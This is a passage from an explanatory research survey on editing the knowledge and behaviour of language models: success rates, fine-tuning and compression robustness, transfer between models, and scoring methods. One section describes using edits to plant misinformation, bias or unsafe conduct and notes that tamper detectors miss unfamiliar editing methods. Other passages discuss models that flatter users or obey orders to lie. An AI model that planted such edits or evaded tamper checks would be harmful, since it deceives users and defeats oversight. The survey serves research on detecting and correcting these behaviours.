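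Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, looked only at edits to LLaVA-1.5 that had fully succeeded on the original image and question. Of these, 62.2% also held for reworded questions and different images and left unrelated inputs alone. Another 28.6% failed on at least one of these variants, 7.2% affected unrelated inputs, and 2.0% did both. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which were scores of at least 0.8 on each kind of variant and at least 0.95 on locality (leaving unrelated inputs unchanged).

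An edit can also score well on average but often fail on one group of images. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, made 500 edits to correct a model's classification of birds as land birds or water birds. They then tested the model on another photo of each species, where guessing would score 50%, and grouped the results by background.

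| Bird and background | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird, water | 60.9% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| Water bird, land | 80.6% | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| Land bird, water | 98.5% | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| Land bird, land | 94.3% | 96.2% | 93.7% |
| All photos | 85.2% | 83.8% | 93.4% |
| All photos, background removed | 87.8% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

LiveEdit, which adjusts hidden vectors, did worst on land birds photographed over water, as expected if it relied on the background. Fine-tuning did worst on water birds over water, where the background should have helped. The choice of edits may explain the fine-tuning result. The edits corrected the model's mistakes, and a model that relies on backgrounds makes more mistakes where the background is misleading. Fine-tuning on those cases could teach the model to associate water with land birds.

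VICE, Wang and colleagues' method, doesn't change the model's weights. It stores each edit with a written summary of the relevant visual evidence, then retrieves the closest edit and adds it to the prompt if it matches closely enough. Its worst group scored 4.7 points below its average, compared with 24.3 for fine-tuning. But VICE was the only one of the three methods whose accuracy fell when the background was removed, so it may still depend partly on it.

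## Do methods built for facts also work on behaviour?

A behaviour is a rule that a model applies to many inputs, such as refusing dangerous requests, flattering users or classifying birds by their background. Correcting the model's labels for 500 birds, one at a time, doesn't necessarily stop it from relying on the background.

A fact has a subject and an answer, and ROME needs both. A behaviour usually has neither. Two requests for help with a crime may not share a single word, and a good refusal can take many forms. If $S$ is the set of inputs where the behaviour should change and $A(x)$ is the set of acceptable replies to input $x$, the edit must achieve

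$$f_e(x)\in A(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } S.$$

It must also leave other inputs alone, including similar ones, such as a novelist's question about the same crime.

One name can also cover several behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, in 13 open models at different stages of training. Every base model already deferred to false claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training. An edit aimed at one of these behaviours could easily leave the other unchanged.

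### Rewriting a rule from one image

Early work on this problem used image classifiers. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) tried to make VGG16, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They replaced the road in one photo of a police van with a snow texture, then edited one layer so that it would respond to the snow as it had to the road.

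The keys are the vectors that enter the layer where the snow is, and the values are the layer's outputs at the same places in the original photo. The update resembles ROME's:

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top.$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, $C$ summarises other keys, and an optimiser chooses $\Lambda$ to bring the outputs close to the target values. The calculation never uses the label "police van", so the edit is not specific to that class.

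The test used real photos of several kinds of vehicle in snow. The edit lowered the error rate across multiple classes, while fine-tuning on the same image did not help. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, or three more misclassified images.

In a second case, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made the image model CLIP mistake household objects for iPods. One edit, which mapped the written word to a blank area, fixed all of these errors in the test. Fine-tuning fixed many of them, but also made the model associate the word with the class in the training image or recognise fewer real iPods.

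Santurkar and colleagues then automated the test by changing one concept across many images, such as turning wheels into wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning reduced errors in the class the examples came from, but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes.

These rules were easier to edit than most because each had a recognisable key. Snow occupies part of an image and can produce similar vectors wherever it appears, but harmful requests have no comparable feature in common. Even with snow, someone has to decide how broadly the rule should apply, since treating snow as road would be a mistake for classes that depend on snow.

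### Detoxification from one example

In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions, such as where to sell stolen art, with 48 attack prompts designed to make a model answer anyway. They did not test ROME or MEMIT because those methods need an explicit subject.

The paper's own method, DINM, edits the model with one harmful request and a safe reply. It picks the layer where the hidden vectors for a safe and an unsafe reply differ most. It then fine-tunes that layer's second feed-forward matrix to make the safe reply more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on an ordinary question. DINM also adds an instruction to every request that the model should answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

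The table shows how often a trained classifier judged replies safe when both the harmful question and the attack prompt were new. It also gives accuracy on trivia questions.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, safe | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, trivia | Mistral-7B, safe | Mistral-7B, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 55.2% | 48.7% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 38.8% | 55.7% | 51.8% | 56.3% |
| MEND | 30.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
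| DINM | 77.5% | 53.4% | 93.6% | 47.5% |
| DINM, weight edit only | 52.2% | 54.3% | 60.6% | 50.6% |
| DINM, added sentence only | 55.3% | 52.3% | 74.8% | 40.8% |

DINM did far better than fine-tuning on a single example, but the last two rows show that the weight edit accounts for only part of the difference. In both models, the added sentence alone produced more safe replies than the edit alone.

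The edited models also refused to answer some harmless questions, such as which city is home to the International Criminal Court, and tended to repeat themselves. Summaries got worse too, with Mistral's score falling from 16.4 to 13.0.

The choice of layer seemed to matter. When Wang and colleagues picked layers at random, Mistral's average safety score fell from 96.6% to 67.9%. The comparison didn't include a fixed, well-chosen layer, which is what Hase and colleagues recommended, so it doesn't contradict their finding that tracing adds little.

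### Edits to an agent's ethical choices

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied ROME to behaviour by writing each behaviour as if it were a fact, with a situation as the subject and an action as the object. In one example, a student is discussing a group project, and the edit makes the model either share the credit or exaggerate its own part. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 scenarios, from everyday manners to a doctor whose patient's family asks for euthanasia.

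ROME and fine-tuning were highly effective at changing the chosen action, in either direction. A single edit could also change a model's accuracy on other moral scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to shift a model's "global moral alignment". But they also require a successful edit to leave behaviour outside the edited scenario unchanged, so the wider shift is a side effect for someone who wants to correct one choice.

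Edits to facts can also change a model's behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined a model after ROME edits, including one about Albania's capital. The edited model often described entertainers as political figures, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change.

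Huang and colleagues report that their edits barely affected general ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 99.6% on the mathematics test GSM8K before editing and at least 99.4% afterwards. The same model scored 73.5% before editing in the CrispEdit experiments, so Huang and colleagues' version of the test was probably too easy, or its scoring too lenient, to reveal much damage.

### Spreading the edit across the model

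Sun, Yan and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit in *Steer2Edit* (2026) to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests. They took the keys from harmful prompts and the values from refusals, and protected the keys of ordinary requests, but the edit had almost no effect.

Their own method spreads small changes over attention heads and feed-forward units throughout the model. It first averages each block's outputs over replies that show the wanted behaviour, then over replies that don't. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$. A component with weights $W$ then receives the update

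$$\Delta W=\lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^\top,\qquad \hat k=\frac{W^\top v}{\|W^\top v\|},$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. The number $\lambda$ is positive if the component's average output points along $v$, negative if it points the other way, and zero if the link is weak. The edit therefore strengthens components that already favour the behaviour and weakens those that oppose it.

| Test | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Steer2Edit |
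|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under attack, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 49.9% | 50.3% | 88.2% |
| Ordinary tasks, same model | 35.5% | 35.0% | 28.0% |
| Truthful answer preferred, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 39.9% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary tasks, same model | 65.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |

The attacks came from two programs that generate text to break a model's refusals. The ordinary tasks covered mathematics, programming and common sense, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat lost about a fifth of its score on them. It also refused more harmless requests, 66.4% compared with 60.1%, on a set chosen because models often refuse them. The loss on ordinary tasks varied widely between models. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat fell from 51.8% to 35.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost less than a point and refused 98.2% of attacks.

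The adapted version of AlphaEdit changed only one layer, left attention unchanged and restricted the direction of the update, and any of these could explain its failure. Steer2Edit's changes for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, but shortening a model's written reasoning required changes to feed-forward units across many layers. The best place to edit therefore depends on the behaviour.

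Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, targeted obedience to orders to lie. They asked models the same 25 questions with instructions to answer falsely and then truthfully, or used a similar set of true and false statements. For each input $j$ to a weight matrix, they measured its average activity under the two instructions, $n_j^F$ and $n_j^T$, and ranked the weights by

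$$|W_{ij}|\left(n_j^F-\frac{n_j^T}{0.37}\right).$$

A weight ranks high if it is large and its input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model is told to lie. The edit weakens, deletes or reverses the top 4% of weights in each matrix.

Across five models told to deceive, editing raised the share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. An answer counted as honest if it matched what the unedited model said when asked plainly. Adding an instruction to be honest instead of editing the models gave 77.4% and 53.8%, respectively.

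A separate edit to counter orders to give sexist answers cut such answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. A fairness instruction alone cut them to 30.2%. As with DINM, combining the edit and the instruction worked best, cutting them to 11.9%. The sexism edit lowered scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The edit against lying made four models comply 8 to 29 points less often with legitimate requests for false statements, mostly because they corrected the facts instead.

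### Fine-tuning on the same examples

The clearest comparison with fine-tuning comes from He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*. Their method uses pairs of good and bad replies to find a few directions, the columns of $V$, along which the model's final hidden vectors differ. As the model writes, HeadEdit changes the hidden vector $h$ to

$$h'=(I-\alpha VV^\top)h,$$

which weakens, removes or reverses the part of $h$ along those directions, depending on $\alpha$. The stored weights stay the same, although the effect is equivalent to temporarily editing the matrix that turns $h$ into word scores.

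He and colleagues used the same pairs to fine-tune small added matrices with DPO, which trains a model to prefer the good reply. The table shows accuracy on three behaviours: using a tool only when necessary, refusing only unsafe requests, and keeping a correct answer under pressure from the user.

| Model | Behaviour | Unedited | HeadEdit | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tool use | 57.0% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
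| Qwen3-4B | Refusal | 60.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophancy | 37.8% | 47.1% | 53.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | Tool use | 52.0% | 54.9% | 54.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | Refusal | 65.7% | 70.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | Sycophancy | 25.3% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Tool use | 63.2% | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Refusal | 85.1% | 86.9% | 79.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Sycophancy | 42.7% | 49.4% | 61.0% |

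In all three models, HeadEdit did better than fine-tuning on tool use but worse on sycophancy, so neither method is better for behaviour in general. HeadEdit mostly preserved Qwen3-4B's general abilities, though its sycophancy setting lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 5.2%.

Sun and colleagues also compared Steer2Edit with fine-tuning. Training all the weights made models refuse more attacks but often made them much worse at ordinary tasks, while training a very small adapter changed almost nothing. The comparison somewhat favours Steer2Edit, because that method used both good and bad replies and fine-tuning used only good ones.

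Editing may also be limited in how far it can change a model's behaviour. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) tried to make models evaluate material as a particular expert would. Edits produced small, useful shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the base model's.

### Does success in one setting predict success in another?

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this with 1,302 facts in seven prompt formats. The formats differed in where the order to lie appeared, what form the answer took and whether the exchange had one turn or several. The researchers built each edit from 200 prompt pairs in one format and tested it in all seven, using new facts and wordings. The table shows the share of honest answers.

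| Model | Other single-turn formats, unedited | Other single-turn formats, edited | Multi-turn, unedited | Multi-turn, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 97.0% | 21.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 97.9% | 60.7% | 86.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.9% | 94.6% | 68.0% | 66.2% |
| Falcon3-3B | 84.7% | 93.6% | 58.4% | 51.3% |

All four edited models did well in single-turn formats they had not seen, but those scores poorly predicted their behaviour in longer conversations, where two of the models were less honest than before the edit. The edit also had no effect on lying prompted by an incentive rather than an order.

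Some edits also changed behaviour they did not target. In Llama, the edit against sexist answers also made the model more honest when ordered to lie, probably because it weakened something that both kinds of obedience share. Wang and colleagues found that detoxifying a model with an example of offensive content could make it safer on questions about physical harm. Both results suggest that transfer depends on whether two behaviours use the same mechanism, which one cannot tell from their names.

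Attackers can also adapt to an edit. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) permanently strengthened attention heads involved in detecting and refusing harmful requests, then generated new attacks against each edited model. The edited models were still substantially safer than the originals. This test is harder than reusing old attacks, but it provides weaker evidence than the proofs of skill removal available for small networks.

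### Harmful edits and how to detect them

The same methods can plant false or harmful content. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that introduced misinformation, bias and unsafe conduct, and found that they barely changed scores on general tests. Its figures for unsafe edits are identical to those of Huang and colleagues, so they don't appear to be independent confirmation.

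Narrower tests did reveal damage. After ROME inserted false facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the false answer 99.1% of the time but kept only 41.7% of its answers to unrelated questions. It kept 95.8% with an editing method that failed to insert the facts. Someone checking a model for tampering would therefore learn more from unrelated questions than from a general benchmark.

Another approach looks for traces of the edit itself. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden vectors and output probabilities to distinguish edited facts from those the model learned in training. The classifier needed little training data and worked on facts from a different domain. Mao and colleagues also detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, and could detect in-context edits from output probabilities alone. But their detectors did not generalise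 well to editing methods missing from their training data, so an attacker using a new method might avoid detection.

Undoing a harmful edit is harder still. Special prompts partly reversed in-context edits, but the results were unstable. Weight edits were difficult to reverse without the original model.

Anyone with a trusted copy of the original model can compare its weights with those of the model in question, or compare digital fingerprints of the weights, like those in BlockCert's certificates. This exposes any change to the weights, whichever editing method made it, but doesn't show what the change does. It also can't detect an in-context edit, which leaves the weights unchanged.

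## Does an edit survive later training or a change of model?

Developers usually change or replace a model after editing it. A company may fine-tune it for customer service, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and replace it when a better model comes out. If these steps remove edits, someone has to repeat every correction, but if edits survive, a harmful one in a model that people download will pass into whatever they build on it.

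### Fine-tuning after an edit

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND and then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights; LoRA, which freezes the weights and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them; and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

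The study covers 254 combinations of model, dataset, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows results on zsRE after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. For zsRE, an edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction.

| Editor and edits | Model | Before | LoRA | DoRA | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 100 | GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 98.0% |
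| MEMIT, 100 | GPT-2 XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, 100 | Llama 2 | 86.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 22.7% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 | GPT-J | 96.6% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 89.4% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 | GPT-2 XL | 62.6% | 20.3% | 20.7% | 63.4% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 | Llama 2 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 48.2% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| AlphaEdit, 100 | GPT-2 XL | 97.2% | 67.8% | 76.7% | 18.0% |
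| AlphaEdit, 100 | Llama 2 | 93.3% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | GPT-J | 89.8% | 50.0% | 23.6% | 74.6% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | GPT-2 XL | 62.3% | 25.8% | 27.5% | 22.1% |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 | Llama 2 | 84.3% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning removed some edits in most conditions, but the amount varied widely. Full fine-tuning cut the success rate of edits in Llama 2 by 71% to 80% in relative terms, whichever editor made them, but barely affected a set of 100 edits in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits intact but cut AlphaEdit's score to roughly the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues measured before any editing. The results for 1,000 edits follow the same pattern. MEND's success rate fell by 23% to 39% after DoRA. Two of AlphaEdit's DoRA scores match the scores before fine-tuning to the second decimal, which may be a copying error.

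Losses were usually smaller under CounterFact's looser probability rule. GPT-J's score with 10,000 MEMIT edits fell from 99.1% to 94.5% after fine-tuning with DoRA. Llama 2 was again less stable. Its score with 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 100% to 66% after fine-tuning with LoRA and to 48% after full fine-tuning. The training data may also matter. In five of six comparisons, fewer edits survived training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, than on common-sense questions.

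Cheng and colleagues also counted how many successful edits later failed, but these counts conflict with their success rates, which are safer to rely on. Their headline figure is that 25.27% of successful edits failed when 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J were followed by LoRA. But the success rate in that condition fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which would require at least 44% of the successful edits to fail. On CounterFact, the mismatch goes the other way: 22.4% of MEMIT's successful edits reportedly failed after LoRA, while the success rate fell by only 4.8 points. They attribute this to other edits starting to work, but fewer than 1% of edits had failed before LoRA, too few to explain the gap.

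Some edits appeared only after fine-tuning. One was meant to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues call these emergent edits and suggest that another edit in the same batch had suppressed the answer until fine-tuning erased that other edit. But "English" is a common answer, so a fine-tuned model might give it even without the edit. Testing a model with the same fine-tuning but no edits would distinguish the two explanations.

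Measurements of the models' hidden vectors suggest why some edits were lost. Fine-tuning moved the vectors much further than editing did, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the change made by editing, and the edits that survived had moved the vectors further than the edits that didn't.

AlphaEdit's losses may have another cause. Cheng and colleagues argue that its edits occupy directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without penalty. But plain gradient descent leaves unused directions alone, because every term in a weight matrix's gradient contains a key from the training text. LoRA could disturb those directions because it starts from a random matrix, and common optimisers could do so because they rescale each weight's gradient separately, but the experiments don't test either possibility.

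### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, so the loss of edited facts needs to be compared with the loss of facts learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, took 150 CounterFact facts that a model already knew with a clear margin. They edited 50 and left the other 100 as a control. They then fine-tuned the model on text that shared no keywords with the test facts. A fact counted as retained if the first meaningful word of the model's answer was right.

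This is how much Llama-3-8B retained after training to follow instructions. MALMEN is a hypernetwork method like MEND.

| Editor | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Wen and Zhang also trained edited GPT-2 XL models on web text, movie-review classification and facts in CounterFact's format. ROME and MEMIT retained the fewest edits after every task except the last, after which ROME retained the most. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME's edits are tied to that format.

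This control doesn't show that edited and pretrained facts are equally durable, even though MALMEN's final scores for the two match. Its edited facts started at 100%, whereas Wen and Zhang report that editing had already reduced the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, and that fine-tuning then changed little. However, fine-tuning an unedited model also reduced the pretrained facts to about 80%.

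After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer had a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for pretrained facts, but the edited facts were lost faster during later training. Losing an edit doesn't necessarily bring the old answer back. One edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and after two passes through the web text, the model's top answer was Intel. Cheng and colleagues changed an engraver's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered "London".

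### Which layers does fine-tuning have to change?

If an edit is stored in a few layers, freezing those layers during later training should preserve it, and training only those layers should remove it. Cheng and colleagues tested both predictions on CounterFact edits made to Llama 2 with AlphaEdit.

| Layers fine-tuned | Success, 100 edits | Task accuracy | Success, 1,000 edits | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
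| None | 96.0% | 2.2% | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| All | 98.0% | 81.7% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 65.4% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 80.6% | 60.3% | 72.5% |

Training only the edited layers removed many edits but lowered the score on the common-sense task by about 16 points. Freezing those layers did not preserve the edits. Surprisingly, training all the layers seems to remove the fewest edits. Cheng and colleagues say this is because training fewer layers forces larger changes in each.

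That result is probably a mistake. The two success rates for all layers, 98.0% and 90.55%, are the same as the paper's DoRA results for GPT-2 XL. The paper's main results for Llama 2 are 61.0% and 56.9% with DoRA, and 66.0% and 52.4% with LoRA. By those figures, training every layer removed at least as many edits as either alternative.

Wen and Zhang had more success with freezing. After single edits near the bottom of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, training only the layers above the 40th preserved edited facts as well as pretrained ones. When they trained five neighbouring layers at a time, they lost the most edits when those layers were centred on the edited one, and fewer when they were further away. Freezing may have failed for Cheng and colleagues because the layers they trained included those next to the edit. They also made at least 100 edits at once. Freezing most of a model limits what it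 can learn, and many edits could eventually occupy every layer.

Wen and Zhang propose that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many phrasings and stores them across many layers, while an edit typically uses one phrasing and changes few layers. Their results only partly fit this explanation. MEMIT spread its edits over six layers and retained fewer of them than ROME, though it made ten edits at a time. MALMEN also changed only six layers, near the top of the model, and retained the most.

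A proper test would vary the number of phrasings and the number of layers separately. Researchers could edit the same facts with one phrasing or 50, in one layer or ten, match the initial success rates, and then give every model the same fine-tuning. The generated documents that Slocum and colleagues used to implant facts would supply the phrasings. The test should also include true facts that are new to the model, such as Burnham's appointment. All of Wen and Zhang's edits were false and their control facts were true, so edits may fade partly because they conflict with what the model has already learned.

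### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a few allowed values. In Lakra and Feng (2026), in *CACHE-UK*, the concern is that an edit can be smaller than the gap between those values. For weights that span a range $R$, $b$ bits give a gap of

$$q=\frac{R}{2^b-1}.$$

With $R=1.5$ and four bits, the gap is 0.1. If an edit raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. But if it raises a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the rounded value goes from 0.3 to 0.4, which is five times the intended change. Over thousands of weights, these errors partly cancel, so an edit can survive even when most of its individual changes are smaller than the gap.

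Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested both kinds of compression on Llama-3-8B after batches of 50 zsRE edits. The table gives the edit scores out of 100, with partial credit for overlapping tokens. AWQ and GPTQ quantize the model, and SparseGPT prunes it. The last column is the MEMIT-edited model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25%.

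| Compression after editing | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 89 | 100 | 61% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95 | 93 | 91 | 59% |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 70 | 83 | 46 | 50% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 79 | 84 | 58 | 59% |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 27 | 35 | 8 | 46% |
| SparseGPT, 25% of weights removed | 96 | 87 | 86 | 60% |
| SparseGPT, 45% removed | 64 | 62 | 36 | 53% |
| SparseGPT, 65% removed | 12 | 3 | 7 | 29% |

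Mild compression did little harm, and all three editors kept their scores at eight bits. But with GPTQ quantization to four bits, LoRA's edit score fell 42 points while the model's MMLU score barely changed. This doesn't prove that edited facts are more fragile than pretrained ones, because MMLU is multiple choice and the edit test isn't.

Some pretrained facts survive quantisation much better than others. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded the activations of four models to four bits. Each model lost 43–51% of the answers that it alone had got right, but only 6–9% of those that all four had got right. Obscure pretrained facts would therefore make a fairer comparison for edits than famous ones.

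Compressing first and editing afterwards often worked better. When 45% of the weights were removed, fine-tuning scored 96 if the edit came after compression and 64 if it came before, though MEMIT scored 62 in either order. GPTQ was an exception, since at four bits fine-tuning scored 79 when the edit came first and 44 when it came second. In these tests, the model had to be decompressed for editing and then compressed again.

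Lakra and Feng edited a three-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits. Adapted versions of four existing methods scored about 100% on the edit prompts but only 12–22% on paraphrases, where their own method scored 28%. Without the same test at full precision, it isn't clear how much of the failure comes from quantization.

Deliberate pruning is far more destructive. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) searched for the weights that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on. Removing a small share of the edited weights, typically under 10%, reversed over 80% of the edits used in the search and over 70% of other edits. The edits had evidently suppressed the original facts without erasing them.

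### Moving an edit to another model

When a new model replaces the old one, a weight edit can't simply be copied across. The entries of $\Delta W$ depend on the directions the old model uses for its keys and outputs, and another model uses different directions even if it stores the same facts. The two models' weight matrices may also differ in shape.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the edit left the output for the unrelated key $(1,-0.25)$ unchanged. A second model could be identical except that the two components of every key are swapped and the weights are rearranged to match. It would give the same answers, but the unrelated key would now be $(-0.25,1)$. Adding the old $\Delta W$ without rearranging it would change the output for that key by 1.5, or 75% of the residual. A fine-tuned copy of the edited model is a more promising target, because its keys start out in the same directions.

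Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindBridge*, avoid the problem by keeping the edits in a separate network. They borrow the design from models that read images, in which an image encoder feeds a language model through a small connecting network. MindBridge's encoder is BERT, with 110 million parameters. It trains on three tasks:

- filling in a missing part of each edited fact;
- producing a vector from the subject and relation that helps a second, frozen BERT predict the new answer;
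- telling edited facts from unrelated ones.

A two-layer network, the projector, then turns the encoder's vector into an input that the language model reads before the question. The earlier steps do not involve the language model, so only the projector needs retraining for a new language model. The projector's training rewards the new answer on edited facts and penalises any change in predictions on unrelated ones.

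The table shows results after 10,000 CounterFact edits.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 45.4% | 39.7% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | MindBridge | 95.6% | 81.1% | 38.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 95.8% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| GPT-J | MindBridge | 94.6% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MEMIT | 84.7% | 41.2% | 64.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MindBridge | 93.9% | 83.4% | 92.1% |

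MindBridge worked much better than MEMIT on reworded prompts in all three models, but in GPT-2 XL it also changed most unrelated answers. On zsRE, its average score stayed almost constant up to 60,000 edits. New edits can go into an additional encoder. With five encoders of 10,000 edits each, LLaMA-3-8B still averaged 88.6% across the three criteria.

These results show that the encoder is reusable, but not how much of the knowledge it carries across. The projector trains on the same 10,000 answers used in the test, so it could learn some of them itself. This training also requires anyone moving to a new model to still have the full list of edits. A stricter test would be to train the projector on half of the edits and test the model on the other half, which only the encoder would have seen. Li and colleagues also tested no model above eight billion parameters.

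*One for All* (2025) instead edits one small model and combines it with several larger ones, using a special token to learn how much weight each should get. Retrieval needs neither a projector nor a second model, because a new language model can use the same stored sentence about Andy Burnham as the old one.

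## What evidence would justify relying on an edit?

Researchers have reported success rates for MEMIT ranging from 0% to 100%. Some of that variation comes from differences in models, datasets and numbers of edits, and some comes from differences in how success was scored. Someone deciding whether to rely on an edited model needs to know what counted as a success and whether a simpler method would have worked better.

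### Teacher forcing and free generation

Suppose an edit should make a model answer "University of Oxford", but the edited model would write "University of Cambridge". With teacher forcing, the model predicts each word after being given the correct words before it. It predicts "University", "of" and "Cambridge". Two of the three words match, so the wrong answer scores 67%. Real tests count tokens instead of words, but the calculation is the same.

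The problem in this example is partial credit, because a word-by-word comparison of the model's own answer with the target would also give two out of three. Teacher forcing raises the score further when a model makes an early mistake. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that should name "BC Jean and Toby Gad" as the writers of the song "If I Were a Boy". Without teacher forcing, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer". With teacher forcing, it still starts with "Beyoncé", but the program replaces this with "BC" and the model then predicts "Jean". It gets three of the five words right.

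Teacher forcing also sets the length of the answer in advance. Scoring stops at the last word of the target, so whatever the model would have written next doesn't count. In free generation, the model writes until it stops by itself, and a strict test scores the whole reply.

### From 96.8% to 38.5%

Yang and colleagues built the QAEdit benchmark from three existing question sets: Natural Questions (taken from Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each of its 19,249 items has a question, its correct answer, a rewording of the question and an unrelated question. For each model, they edited only the answers it had got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 items. The edits were therefore real corrections, and the unedited models scored zero by design.

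They scored single edits in two ways. The older way uses the bare question, teacher forcing and the share of matching tokens. Their own way, called WILD, puts a short instruction before the question, lets the model write freely until it stops, and asks GPT-4o mini whether the reply is correct. They also made 1,000 edits in sequence, on questions that all the unedited models had got wrong. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

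| Editor | Single edits, older scoring | Single edits, WILD | 1,000 edits, WILD | Locality after 1,000 edits, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% | 12.4% | 21.0% |

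The average for single edits fell from 96.8% to 38.5%. Scores also fell on the older datasets, so harder questions don't explain the drop. Across three models, the average fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. On QAEdit's reworded questions, it fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

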